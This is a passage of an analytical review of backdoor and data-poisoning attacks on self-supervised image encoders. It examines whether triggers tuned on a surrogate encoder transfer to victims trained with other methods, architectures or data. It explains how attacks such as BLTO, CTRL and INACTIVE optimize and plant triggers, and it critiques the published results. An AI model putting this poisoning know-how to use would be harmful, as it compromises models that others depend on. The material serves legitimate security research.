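# Transfer of optimized backdoor triggers across self-supervised methods, architectures and datasets

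## What does it mean for a backdoor trigger to transfer?

A backdoor is a hidden flaw that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. The model handles ordinary inputs normally, but a particular pattern in the input, called the trigger, makes it give the answer the attacker chose. In image recognition, the trigger can be a colored square on a photograph or a change to the pixels too slight for a person to notice. Much of the research on backdoors concerns classifiers that learn from labeled pictures. Newer research concerns encoders, which are networks that learn from unlabeled pictures to turn an image into a list of numbers. Other people later build classifiers that use these numbers. Developers often gather the unlabeled pictures from the public web, in quantities too large for anyone to check.

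An attacker can slip doctored images into such a collection, but someone else will do the training, with a method, a network and many other images that the attacker never sees. Some attackers therefore tune the trigger beforehand on an encoder of their own, the surrogate, hoping the trigger will also work on the encoder under attack, the victim. If it does, the trigger transfers. Researchers claim generality for at least three different findings, and only one of them bears on the attacker's problem of not knowing how the victim will be trained.

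### Training an encoder without labels

The encoder is trained to give similar pictures similar lists of numbers. Self-supervised methods have no labels to mark which pictures are similar, so they create similar pairs by randomly altering one picture in two ways. They then adjust the encoder until both versions get nearly the same list.

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) describes a method of this kind called SimCLR. Its alterations, or augmentations, are random cropping, color distortion and blur. The encoder learns to ignore what the augmentations change and keep what they preserve, which is roughly the object in the picture. The choice of augmentations therefore matters a great deal. Two crops of one photograph usually share the same colors, so with cropping alone a network can match them by color and learn little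 else. Color distortion prevents this by altering the colors of each crop.

After training, a developer freezes the encoder and fits a simple classifier to its outputs for a set of labeled pictures. Chen and colleagues reached 76.5 percent accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, which matched a common network trained on the labels from the start. Many such classifiers can share one encoder, and because each works only from the encoder's output, a flaw in the encoder can affect them all.

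However, an encoder can also make two views agree by giving every picture the same list of numbers, which makes it useless. Researchers call this collapse, and the four methods relevant here differ mainly in how they avoid it.

SimCLR uses negative examples. While it pulls the two views of one picture together, it pushes them away from the views of every other picture in the same training batch. For two views $i$ and $j$ of one picture, the quantity that training reduces is

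$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

where $z$ is the network's output for a view, sim is the cosine similarity of two outputs, $\tau$ is a constant, and the sum runs over all the other views in the batch. A batch of 8,192 pictures supplies 16,382 negatives for each pair.

MoCo, introduced in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019), also needs negatives but keeps them in a queue across batches. A second copy of the encoder, the momentum copy, produces the queue entries. Its weights slowly follow those of the main encoder, so old and new entries remain comparable.

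*Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) introduced BYOL, which does not need negatives. One network, with a small extra part called a predictor, is trained to predict from one view a second network's output for the other view. The second network is again a slowly updated copy of the first.

SimSiam also drops the slow copy. Both views pass through the same encoder, but one side has a predictor, and training stops the gradient on the other side, treating its output as a fixed target. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, found that removing the stop-gradient reduced ImageNet accuracy from 67.7 percent to 0.1 percent, which is no better than guessing. They describe SimSiam as BYOL without the momentum encoder.

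The four methods all train a model to bring the representations of two views of the same image closer together, but they differ in their other components. This similarity gives some reason to expect a trigger to transfer from one method to another, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

The developer also has to choose the network. A ResNet is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and uses the same weights at every position, so it processes a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears. It builds up from local detail, and shortcut connections between its layers make deep versions trainable. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer on. It can therefore relate distant parts of the image at once. Any of the four methods can, in principle, train either network.

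### From poisoned images to a wrong answer

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, describe the usual conditions of a poisoning attack. The attacker can alter a small share of the training images and can collect some pictures of the target class, called reference images, from public sources. The attacker cannot interfere with the training and does not know its method, network or settings, or the rest of the data. Because there are no labels, the attacker also cannot put a trigger on a picture of a cat and label it "truck", as was possible in many older attacks.

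The patch attack in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, by Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, is the easiest example to follow of how unlabeled pictures can teach a false association. They used ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and one of their target classes was the Rottweiler. They pasted a small, visible colored square, 50 by 50 pixels, at a random spot on each of the roughly 1,300 training pictures of Rottweilers. Then they trained an encoder on the whole dataset with MoCo v2, an updated version of MoCo. Random cropping sometimes turns a poisoned picture into one view that contains the square and another that shows only the dog. Training pulls these two views together like any other pair, so the square ends up close to Rottweilers in the encoder's output.

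Next they fitted a classifier to this encoder, using only clean labeled pictures. Finally they pasted the square onto the validation pictures. Of the 4,950 that showed something other than a Rottweiler, the classifier labeled 3,441, or about 70 percent, as Rottweilers. With an encoder trained on clean data, the same square caused 14 such errors. On pictures without the square, accuracy was 67.98 percent with the poisoned encoder and 68.04 percent with the clean one, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

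If the cropping explanation is right, methods that never pull two views together should resist the attack. Saha and colleagues tested two older methods of this kind. Jigsaw trains the network to work out the arrangement of shuffled tiles, and RotNet trains it to predict how far a picture has been rotated. Across five pairs of target class and square, the number of triggered pictures wrongly assigned to the target class ranged from 19 to 47 for Jigsaw and from 9 to 103 for RotNet, compared with 409 to 4,024 for MoCo v2 and 2,104 to 4,588 for BYOL. These results fit the explanation well, but they don't isolate the effect of pulling views together, because the older methods also differ in other ways and produce much weaker encoders. The ranges also show how much the result depends on the class and the square within a single training method.

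### Measuring an attack

Four quantities recur in this literature, and an invented example illustrates them. CIFAR-10 contains small images in ten classes, with 50,000 training images (5,000 per class) and 10,000 test images. Suppose an attacker wants a model to classify images as trucks and adds a trigger to 500 of the training images of trucks. The poisoning rate is the poisoned share of the whole training set, which is 500 of 50,000, or 1 percent. The class coverage is the poisoned share of the target class, which is 500 of 5,000, or 10 percent.

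Now the victim trains an encoder and builds a classifier. The classifier gets 9,100 of the 10,000 untouched test pictures right, so its clean accuracy is 91 percent. Someone then adds the trigger to the 9,000 test pictures that show no truck, and the classifier labels 7,200 of them as trucks, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 80 percent.

The first two numbers are easy to confuse, which makes some attacks look better than they are. Sun and colleagues poison 1 percent of the data by default. With balanced classes, that equals a tenth of a class on CIFAR-10 and a full class on ImageNet-100. Saha and colleagues use "injection rate" to mean class coverage, so their rate of 1.00 is only about 1 percent of the training set. Coverage affects the outcome. When they halved it to about 650 pictures, the average number of pictures wrongly classified as the target class, such as Rottweiler or laptop,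 fell from 2,383 to 571 with MoCo v2.

Every ASR should also be reported with the trigger's success rate on a clean encoder, because some pictures will be classified as the target even without poisoning. A classifier that guesses among ten classes assigns about a tenth of all pictures to the target, and an optimized trigger may fool even an encoder that never trained on poisoned data. Papers also use different names for accuracy. Several reserve "clean accuracy" for the unpoisoned model and use "backdoor accuracy" or "benign accuracy" for the poisoned one. Here, clean accuracy means accuracy on pictures without a trigger, whether or not the encoder was poisoned.

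### Three findings that pass for generality

Some attacks succeed against several kinds of victim with one fixed trigger. The colored squares used by Saha and colleagues worked on both MoCo v2 and BYOL. Another example is CTRL, which Li and colleagues published in 2022 and which adds a fixed, faint pattern to the frequency components of an image. Defenders should care about such attacks, but nobody tuned these triggers on an encoder, so there is no surrogate for the victim to differ from. Success on two methods is evidence that the methods have something in common. It does not show whether a trigger fitted closely to one encoder would work on another, since the close fit might not carry over.

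Other attacks have very high reported success across methods because the attacker trains the encoder. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024; published at CVPR 2025) presents one such attack, INACTIVE, whose victims download an encoder that the attacker has modified. The attacker starts with a clean, trained encoder and knows the method and augmentations used to train it. The attacker then alternates between adjusting the network that generates the trigger and adjusting the encoder. The trigger network is adjusted so that the encoder represents triggered images similarly to reference images of the target class, while their colors stay distinct from anything the augmentations would produce. The encoder is adjusted to bring the representations of triggered and reference images closer together while preserving those of clean images.

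INACTIVE's headline ASR of 99.09 percent is an average over six pairs of datasets, all tested with a SimCLR encoder. Each pair has one dataset for training the encoder and one for the later classifier. For other training methods, the supplement to *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* reports an average ASR of 99.62 percent across MoCo, SimSiam, BYOL and the clustering method SwAV.

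The supplement also contains a clue that the trigger changed from method to method. It lists a signal-to-noise ratio that measures how much the triggered images differ, pixel by pixel, from the originals. On the STL-10 dataset, the ratio is 26.74 for MoCo, 31.44 for BYOL and 32.46 for SimSiam. The ratio doesn't depend on the encoder, so it should have been the same for all three methods if they shared a trigger. The tests therefore appear to be separate attacks, each with its own trigger and its own altered encoder.

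When Zhang and colleagues removed the part of the generator's training that draws triggered pictures toward the reference images, the ASR on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.58 to 10.22 percent, about the level of guessing, even though the attacker was still altering the encoder. This shows how closely the trigger and the encoder are fitted to each other. The high average ASRs also need to be read alongside the accuracy on clean pictures. With SimSiam and a dataset of traffic signs, the ASR was 99.90 percent, but accuracy on clean pictures was only 28.99 percent. The table gives no figure for the untouched encoder, so it doesn't show whether the attack lowered the accuracy or the encoder was poor to begin with.

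*DSBA* (Wang, Hasan and colleagues, March 2026) is of the same kind. The attacker provides the encoder and fully controls its architecture and training, so the attack applies only when customers take an encoder from an untrusted source, as the paper acknowledges. The first half of training updates only the trigger generator, and the second half alternates between updating the generator and the encoder. The average ASR over nine pairs of datasets is 96.02 percent, and Wang and colleagues also report consistently high success with SimCLR, MoCo, BYOL and SwAV, and on two ResNets and a vision transformer. They take the results on different architectures as confirmation that the attack generalizes regardless of architecture. That may well be fair for a provider who builds each encoder, but it does not help predict whether a trigger tuned on a ResNet would survive in a vision transformer that somebody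 else trained. The algorithm's "poisoning rate" is a setting in the attacker's own training loop and does not measure how many poisoned images an attacker got into someone else's dataset.

Zhang and colleagues compare their near-perfect scores with those of poisoning attacks in one table, and they note that the threat models differ. This caveat matters more than the scores, because an attacker who can modify the encoder should beat one who can only add images to the training data. The margin between them reflects the difference in access at least as much as the quality of the trigger.

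In the narrow sense that matters to a poisoner, an optimized trigger transfers if it is tuned on a surrogate and still works, without further tuning, on a victim that differs from the surrogate in some known respect. The victim trains from scratch on data that includes the poisoned images. The main published case is BLTO, an attack by Sun and colleagues, which tunes its trigger against a simulated victim that keeps training on the poisoned data. Their default surrogate uses SimSiam and a ResNet, and they test the trigger on victims that use other methods, architectures or data mixtures.

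Such a mismatched test needs to be compared with a test in which the surrogate and victim match, using the same target class, trigger strength and poisoning rate. The difference in ASR between the two tests measures how much the mismatch weakens the attack. A high ASR on a mismatched victim can't establish this by itself, because some victims may be easier to backdoor than the surrogate was.

Even a matched comparison can mislead if changing the method also changes other training settings. In the settings listed in the INACTIVE supplement, BYOL's random crops can be as small as 8 percent of the image, while the minimum for MoCo and SimSiam is 20 percent, and MoCo distorts colors at half the strength of the other two. A researcher who replaces a SimSiam victim with a BYOL victim under these settings changes both the momentum copy and the cropping. If the ASR then drops, either change could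 be the cause, and only a further test with the augmentations held constant would separate them.

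## Why might a trigger tuned on one encoder work on another?

In BLTO, the attacker tunes the trigger on a surrogate encoder while the surrogate trains on poisoned images. Sun and colleagues argue that a trigger that fools this surrogate is "likely to adapt to unseen victims". How far to trust this inference depends on why the trigger worked. The surrogate may have learned from the poisoned images to associate the trigger with the target class, or the trigger may have resembled the target class from the start.

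### Tuning against a simulated victim

BLTO's trigger is not one fixed pattern. A small network, the generator, takes a picture and returns a slightly altered copy, in which no color value has moved by more than 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The attacker tunes this generator by alternating between two steps. The inner step trains the surrogate for a while with an ordinary self-supervised method, on data that include triggered pictures of the target class. The outer step holds the surrogate still and changes the generator, so that triggered pictures of every kind land closer to clean pictures of the target class in the surrogate's output. In symbols:

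$$\max_{\psi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[S\big(f_{\theta}(t_1(g_{\psi}(x))),\, f_{\theta}(t_2(x_r))\big)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta = \arg\min_{\theta'} \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_b}\, \mathcal{L}_{CL}(x;\theta')$$

Here $g_\psi$ is the generator, $f_\theta$ the surrogate, $x$ any clean image, $x_r$ a reference image, $t_1$ and $t_2$ random augmentations, and $S$ a similarity measure. $\mathcal{L}_{CL}$ is the self-supervised loss, and $D_b$ is the clean data plus the triggered reference images.

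The condition on the right is the part that matters for transfer, because it keeps the surrogate changing in response to the poison. If the attacker tuned a trigger against a frozen encoder instead, the trigger might exploit quirks that vanish when somebody trains a new one. Sun and colleagues also restart the surrogate from scratch at intervals to escape poor local solutions. As a side effect, the generator is tuned against many encoders at many stages of training. These encoders all share one method and one architecture, though, so they vary much less than the encoders the attacker might meet. The simulation is also approximate, because the formula assumes a fully trained surrogate, while the algorithm trains it for a limited number of steps between changes to the generator.

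### How poison ties a trigger to a class

The case for transfer across methods rests on what the methods have in common. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, described two properties of a good encoder whose outputs all have length one, so that every picture becomes a point on a sphere. Alignment means that two views of one picture land close together. Uniformity means that different pictures spread evenly over the sphere. Wang and Isola measured the two with these losses:

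$$\mathcal{L}_{align} = \mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-f(x^+)\|^{a}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{uniform} = \log \mathbb{E}\, e^{-t\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2}$$

where $x$ and $x^+$ are views of the same picture, $x$ and $y$ are independent pictures, and $a$ and $t$ are positive constants. The alignment loss falls as the two views approach each other, and the uniformity loss falls as unrelated pictures move apart. They proved that, as the number of negative examples grows without limit, the kind of loss used in SimCLR and MoCo splits into two parts. Perfect alignment minimizes one, and perfect uniformity, where an encoder can achieve it, minimizes the other.

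Suppose a poisoner adds the same faint pattern to 500 truck pictures. Alignment helps the attack by drawing the pattern toward trucks, as it drew the colored square toward Rottweilers in the patch attack. But uniformity pushes the 500 different pictures apart even though they all share it, which weakens the pattern as a common feature. Sun and colleagues attribute the modest success of fixed-trigger attacks to this push and to augmentations that damage the trigger.

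The theorem does not cover BYOL or SimSiam, because neither uses negatives. Sun and colleagues credit SimSiam's stop-gradient with the same spreading effect and offer some measurements in support. They tracked both losses on the poisoned images while SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam victims trained. With SimCLR, BLTO's images had a lower alignment loss and a higher uniformity loss than images carrying a patch or the CTRL trigger, and the other two methods showed a similar pattern. They take the high uniformity loss as a sign that the trigger resists the spreading, which may be right. But triggered images packed into one tight cluster will have a high uniformity loss whatever caused the clustering, so the measurement shows little more than that the attack worked.

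Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, the paper that introduced CTRL, tried to write the tie down explicitly. They assume that the representation of a triggered picture is a blend:

$$f(x_*) = (1-\alpha)f(x) + \alpha f(r)$$

where $x$ is a clean picture of the target class, $r$ is the trigger, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the trigger in the blend. Training raises the similarity of two views of the triggered picture, and under this assumption that similarity is

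$$s(x_*,x_*) = (1-\alpha)^2\, s(x,x) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\big[s(x,r) + s(r,x)\big] + \alpha^2\, s(r,r)$$

where $s(u,v)$ is the inner product of the encoder's outputs for one view of $u$ and another view of $v$. The terms with squared weights measure the similarity of truck to truck and trigger to trigger. The bracket measures the similarity of truck to trigger, so increasing the whole sum also moves the trigger closer to trucks. Li and colleagues call this entanglement. The bracket's weight, $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, approaches zero when the trigger is too faint to register or so strong that it masks the truck.

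From here they derive a lower bound of $\alpha - \epsilon/(2(1-\alpha))$ on the average similarity between a clean truck and a triggered picture of something else, where $\epsilon$ is the encoder's shortfall from perfect alignment. With $\epsilon = 0.02$, the bound is 0.48 at $\alpha = 0.5$, 0.80 at $\alpha = 0.9$ and slightly below zero at $\alpha = 0.99$. So the guaranteed entanglement peaks at an intermediate strength, though the peak is toward the strong end for a well-aligned encoder.

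Entanglement could keep rising while its lower bound falls, so this does not prove that entanglement itself peaks.

The derivation also leaves out the rescaling of encoder outputs to length one, and its argument depends partly on that omission. A mixture of two different points on a sphere lies inside the sphere, so an encoder that rescales its outputs cannot blend in exactly this way. After rescaling, the representations of two views of a triggered truck can match exactly while those of the truck and the trigger stay far apart.

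The measurements are stronger evidence. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues took 1,000 triggered images, found the 100 nearest neighbors of each among augmented clean images, and measured what share belonged to the target class. As they strengthened the trigger, that share rose from 0 to 100 percent and then fell back to 0. The ASR followed the same pattern with a lag. In a supervised attack, the ASR instead rose to about 100 percent and stayed there.

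If this account is right, transfer may not be easy. The weight $\alpha$ depends on both the trigger and how strongly a particular encoder responds to it, so the best strength for the surrogate could be too faint or too strong for the victim.

Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, argue that attacks which rely on the trigger and target appearing together are fragile because they do little to suppress the other features in the image. A panda with a trigger on it still has the features of a panda. They split its representation into a part of length $a$ along the target's direction and a part of length $b$ at right angles to it, so its cosine similarity to the target is $a/\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. Tying the trigger to the target raises $a$, but an attacker who controls training can also shrink $b$. This helps to explain another of the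 CTRL results, because the trigger only has to appear with the target, such as a truck, in training, but has to outweigh the panda's features at test time. With the strength of the poison fixed, Li and colleagues raised the ASR of a SimCLR victim on CIFAR-10 from 36 to 99 percent by strengthening only the trigger on the test pictures.

### Two routes to the target class

In everything described so far, the poison creates the association between the trigger and the target class. CTRL shows that poisoning alone can be enough. On CIFAR-10, its fixed trigger had a success rate of 9.93 percent on a clean SimCLR encoder, which is about chance, and 85.3 percent on a poisoned one.

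A trigger could also succeed because it already resembles features that most competent encoders use to recognize the target class. If the target class is trucks, the trigger might contain faint traces of wheels or a boxy outline. Such a trigger would need little or no poisoned data to work.

BLTO's outer step does not distinguish between these routes. The generator scores equally well whether the surrogate has learned the association from the poison or the generator adds faint truck features to every picture. Sun and colleagues' account is compatible with both. When the target was the nautilus, a shelled sea animal, they saw tentacle-like patterns in the trigger, and they attribute part of the attack's strength to the trigger's resemblance to the target. Chen, Gui and colleagues report an ASR of 80 to 90 percent for BLTO even without backdoor training.

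The fullest argument that triggers transfer because they use features of the target class comes from supervised learning. In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tune a trigger to make a surrogate classifier more confident about pictures that already belong to the target class. They describe the trigger as a direction toward the inside of the class. That direction should depend mostly on the target pictures and less on where the borders with other classes lie, so it should still work when the model or data changes.

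Their tests on CIFAR-10 fit this idea. Across nine surrogate-victim pairings of three convolutional networks, the ASR ranged from 82.05 to 100 percent. Against an EfficientNet victim, a GoogLeNet surrogate reached 100 percent, while an EfficientNet surrogate reached 87.82 percent. Zeng and colleagues conclude that how well a surrogate performs the task matters more than how closely it resembles the victim. However, every victim had trained on 25 poisoned images, so learning from those images may have contributed to the results.

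The two routes should produce different results. If the victim learns the association from the poison, the trigger should fail on a clean encoder, and the ASR should rise as the attacker adds poisoned images. Transfer should then suffer when the victim's augmentations remove the trigger or when its training method pushes the representations of different images apart more strongly. If the trigger relies on existing features, it should work on a clean encoder, and its success should vary little with the poisoning rate. Transfer should then depend mainly on how similarly the surrogate and victim represent the target class, so a poor surrogate or a difficult target class could reduce it more than a change of training method.

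A trigger can use both routes at once. If it already looks a little like a truck, the encoder has less to learn from the poisoned images. How much the trigger relies on each route matters to a defender, because removing every poisoned image from the training set would stop an attack that depends on learned association, but not one whose trigger works on clean encoders.

### Taking the simulated training away

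Sun and colleagues removed one step of BLTO at a time to measure how much each contributes, using ResNet-18 victims on CIFAR-10. They also tested Narcissus on self-supervised victims, letting it change each color value by up to 32, four times BLTO's default limit. The table gives the ASR for each test.

| Trigger | SimCLR victim | BYOL victim | SimSiam victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLTO, both steps | 91.27% | 97.17% | 84.63% |
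| BLTO, outer step only | 71.98% | 60.13% | 17.44% |
| BLTO, inner step only | 12.84% | 11.97% | 12.01% |
| Narcissus | 73.01% | 58.64% | 3.48% |

The paper gives the BYOL figure as 97.17 percent in one table and 94.78 percent in two others, without explaining the difference. The gap is small compared with the effects in the ablation, but it is a reason not to read much into differences of two or three points.

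With the inner step alone, the generator stays untuned, and the ASR is barely above the 10 percent expected from guessing. Poisoning 1 percent of the data is evidently not enough to teach a victim an arbitrary faint pattern. With the outer step alone, the trigger keeps much of its effect on SimCLR and BYOL but loses nearly all of it on SimSiam. Adding the simulated training raises the ASR by about 19 points on SimCLR, 37 on BYOL and 67 on SimSiam. Sun and colleagues conclude that a generator tuned without it is less likely to work in practice, which seems fair.

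The contribution of the simulated training is less clear. The largest gain is on the SimSiam victim, which uses the same method as the default surrogate. The inner step may be fitting the trigger to SimSiam in particular. Or SimSiam may be hard to fool with any trigger that wasn't tuned against self-supervised training, as the failure of Narcissus on SimSiam suggests. Repeating the ablation with a SimCLR or BYOL surrogate would help separate the two explanations. Sun and colleagues tried other surrogates, but only with both steps in place.

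Narcissus performs almost exactly like the outer step alone on SimCLR and BYOL, even though it has a larger limit and was tuned on a classifier trained with labels. Its transfer to encoders trained without labels gives some support for shared features. But the sharing is only partial, since the result on SimSiam is 3.48 percent. This is below chance, so the trigger apparently pushed pictures toward other classes.

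Triggers may transfer poorly from supervised to contrastive training partly because the two methods learn poisoned images differently. Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, found that supervised networks learn poisoned images much faster than clean ones and place them in a cluster of their own, apart from the target class whose label they share. In contrastive training, the loss on both kinds of image fell at a similar pace and the clusters overlapped. A contrastive encoder has no labels to link a separate cluster to a class, so the trigger has to place images among those of the target class. This is a good reason to doubt that an arbitrary supervised trigger will transfer. It explains less about Narcissus, whose trigger is already designed to move images toward the inside of the target class. The harsher augmentations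 of self-supervised training don't explain why Narcissus failed only on SimSiam, because SimCLR and BYOL victims also use color distortion.

All the victims in the table were trained on poisoned data. The 72 percent that the outer step alone achieves against SimCLR could therefore come from features the encoder would have learned from clean data, from an association it learned from the poisoned data, or from both. Testing the same trigger on a SimCLR encoder trained on clean data would show how much of the 72 percent depends on poisoning.

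## Does a trigger tuned on one self-supervised method work on the others?

Triggers tuned on one method worked on the others in Sun and colleagues' tests of BLTO. A trigger tuned on a SimSiam surrogate worked about as well on SimCLR and BYOL victims as on SimSiam victims. In tests with other surrogates, knowing the victim's method would have helped the attacker little on average. However, this evidence covers three methods and comes mostly from one paper. The paper's table for a fourth method, MoCo, appears to contain copying errors, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test on newer methods.

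### One surrogate, three kinds of victim

The main test used three datasets, with trucks as the target class on CIFAR-10, apples on CIFAR-100 and the nautilus on ImageNet-100. For each dataset, Sun and colleagues tuned a trigger on a SimSiam surrogate, with the usual limit of 8 steps per color value, and poisoned 1 percent of the training set. They then trained victims with SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, the poisoned 1 percent was the entire target class.

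They measured the ASR with a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives a picture the most common label among the labeled pictures whose representations are closest to its own. For comparison, they also ran two attacks with fixed triggers, CTRL and the colored patch of Saha and colleagues. The table gives the ASR for each test.

| Dataset | Attack | SimCLR victim | BYOL victim | SimSiam victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
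| CIFAR-10 | BLTO | 91.27% | 94.78% | 84.63% |
| CIFAR-10 | CTRL | 32.18% | 23.88% | 34.76% |
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | 20.81% | 17.04% | 12.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | BLTO | 90.38% | 92.13% | 86.21% |
| CIFAR-100 | CTRL | 53.49% | 85.67% | 64.98% |
| CIFAR-100 | Patch | 33.61% | 41.58% | 10.17% |
| ImageNet-100 | BLTO | 96.45% | 99.82% | 98.58% |
| ImageNet-100 | CTRL | 46.58% | 43.16% | 35.62% |
| ImageNet-100 | Patch | 6.20% | 13.86% | 13.10% |

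BLTO beats both fixed triggers in all nine comparisons, though on CIFAR-100 with BYOL it leads CTRL by only 6 points. It lowers the victim's accuracy on clean pictures by about one point at most. For encoders trained without poison, the paper reports an ASR of about 10 percent on CIFAR-10 and 1 percent on the other two datasets, which is chance level. It doesn't specify which trigger, if any, the test pictures carried, so these figures don't show how well BLTO's own trigger works on a clean encoder.

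The victim uses the method the trigger was tuned on only in the SimSiam column. Five of the six scores in the other two columns are higher than the SimSiam score on the same dataset, so a trigger does not always lose strength when the victim uses another method. The exception is SimCLR on ImageNet-100, which is about 2 points below SimSiam. On CIFAR-10, the other two methods score about 7 and 10 points above SimSiam.

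This is good evidence that the trigger isn't specific to SimSiam, but weaker evidence that it loses no effectiveness on methods it wasn't tuned on. SimSiam could be harder to attack, which would hide a loss on the other two. The fixed triggers, which weren't tuned on any method, offer a rough check. On CIFAR-10, the patch does worst on SimSiam, but CTRL does best there. On CIFAR-100 both do best on BYOL, and on ImageNet-100 CTRL does best on SimCLR. There is no stable ranking of the three methods by vulnerability, so there is no simple way to correct BLTO's scores for differences in vulnerability.

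The ImageNet-100 scores are even weaker evidence about the effect of mismatch. They are all above 96 percent, so a trigger that was somewhat weaker on one method could still get nearly every picture into the target class. A lower poisoning rate or a fainter trigger would make differences easier to detect.

In the main test, the surrogate and its victims also had the same type of network and drew on the same dataset. Their random crops, flips, color changes and grayscale conversions had the same settings, and the default augmentations differed only in blurring, which was used only for the surrogate. The test is therefore close to a controlled comparison in which only the method changes, but a real attacker would probably face several mismatches at once.

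The comparison also isn't perfectly controlled. Sun and colleagues trained SimSiam with one public code base and took their SimCLR and BYOL implementations from the code released with CTRL, so differences in results between SimSiam and the other two methods could partly come from the code.

Such differences can change the ASR substantially. CTRL's own paper reports an ASR of 85.3 percent with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, compared with 32.18 percent in the table. For BYOL on the same dataset, Zhang and colleagues cite an ASR of 61.90 percent for CTRL, compared with 23.88 percent in the table. Sun and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the victim's training code. Their code produced encoders with almost 90 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, while CTRL's original setup reached 80.2 percent. They argue that their accuracy is closer to standard practice, since the SimCLR paper reports 90.6 percent.

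That is a reasonable defense of the baseline, though they didn't vary the settings one by one to find which of them weakened CTRL. If they are right about the cause, two victims both called SimCLR can differ by 53 points in how vulnerable they are to the same attack. No change of method in the table makes that much difference to any of the three attacks. A claim that an attack transfers to SimCLR therefore applies only to a particular implementation, and a defender who trains SimCLR differently might see quite different results.

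### Changing the surrogate

Separating the effect of mismatch from the victim's vulnerability requires varying the surrogate too. Sun and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, again with trucks as the target class, by also tuning BLTO on BYOL and SimCLR surrogates. The table gives the ASR for all nine pairs, with the matched ones in bold.

| Surrogate | SimCLR victim | BYOL victim | SimSiam victim | Average |
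|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimSiam | 91.27% | 94.78% | **84.63%** | 90.2% |
| BYOL | 71.95% | **76.40%** | 74.08% | 74.1% |
| SimCLR | **91.45%** | 78.58% | 87.62% | 85.9% |
| Average | 84.9% | 83.3% | 82.1% | 83.4% |

The averages for matched and mismatched pairs are nearly the same:

$$\text{matched} = \frac{84.63 + 76.40 + 91.45}{3} \approx 84.2$$

$$\text{mismatched} = \frac{91.27 + 94.78 + 71.95 + 74.08 + 78.58 + 87.62}{6} \approx 83.0$$

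Each method is the surrogate in one matched pair and two mismatched pairs, and the victim equally often. A surrogate that produces strong triggers, or a victim that is easy to attack, therefore raises both averages by the same amount. This makes the comparison fairer than the one in the main test, and the difference is about 1 point. Elsewhere, the paper gives BLTO's score with a SimSiam surrogate and a BYOL victim as 97.17 percent, and using that figure would shrink the difference to 0.7 points.

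Although the average is near zero, individual pairs differ widely. Against a BYOL victim, the matching BYOL surrogate achieved an ASR of 76.40 percent, the lowest of the three surrogates and 18 points below the SimSiam surrogate. Against a SimSiam victim, the SimCLR surrogate did 3 points better than the SimSiam surrogate. The matching surrogate was best only against a SimCLR victim, and its lead of 0.18 points is far too small to be meaningful.

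The choice of surrogate affected the scores much more than whether the surrogate and victim used the same method. The averages for the three surrogates range from 74 to 90 percent, while those for the three victims all lie between 82 and 85 percent. In a standard breakdown of the variance, the surrogate accounts for about 73 percent of the variation among the nine scores and the victim for about 2 percent. The remaining quarter comes from particular combinations, such as the unexpectedly low score of the SimCLR surrogate on BYOL. The quality of the victims doesn't explain the pattern, since all nine encoders classified between 89 and 92 percent of clean pictures correctly.

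The table also suggests that SimSiam victims resisted Narcissus and the version of BLTO without simulated training probably because neither trigger was tuned against some form of self-supervised training. Triggers tuned on SimCLR and BYOL surrogates reached 87.62 and 74.08 percent on SimSiam, which would be unlikely if the simulated training only fitted the trigger to SimSiam. However, the triggers from these two surrogates might have worked on SimSiam even without the simulated training.

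### How much can nine scores support?

All nine scores come from one dataset, one target class and one type of network. Sun and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary from run to run, so a 1-point difference between matched and mismatched pairs is indistinguishable from zero, as are many larger differences.

Each row of the table also appears to use a single trigger, so the nine scores probably come from only three triggers and are not fully independent. A poor trigger would lower all three scores in its row. The optimization can get stuck in a poor solution, so the BYOL surrogate's low average might reflect one bad run rather than anything about BYOL.

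Without BYOL as either surrogate or victim, four scores remain. The two matched ones average 88.0 percent and the two mismatched ones 89.4, so mismatch still does no visible harm. But the advantage of one surrogate over another almost disappears, with SimSiam averaging 88.0 percent and SimCLR 89.5. The finding that the choice of surrogate matters a lot therefore depends on the tests that involve BYOL.

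The paper is inconsistent about which surrogate methods the attacker used. The main text announces results for MoCo and SimCLR, but the appendix presents BYOL and SimCLR. This may be a slip in the main text, since the appendix names BYOL in both its description and its table. The discrepancy matters because most of the surrogate effect depends on the BYOL row.

If the effect is real, BYOL's slowly updated copy of the main network might be part of the reason, because anything the main network learns from the poison takes time to reach the copy. Since BLTO trains its surrogate only briefly between changes to the trigger, the generator might be adapting to encoders that have hardly responded to the poison yet. Nobody has tested this, and longer simulated training would be a simple first test.

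Among these three methods, training with a different method than the attacker expected gave developers no consistent protection, and keeping the method secret would probably not have helped much either. In the pair where the attack was least effective, it still sent 72 percent of triggered pictures to the target class.

### The MoCo result

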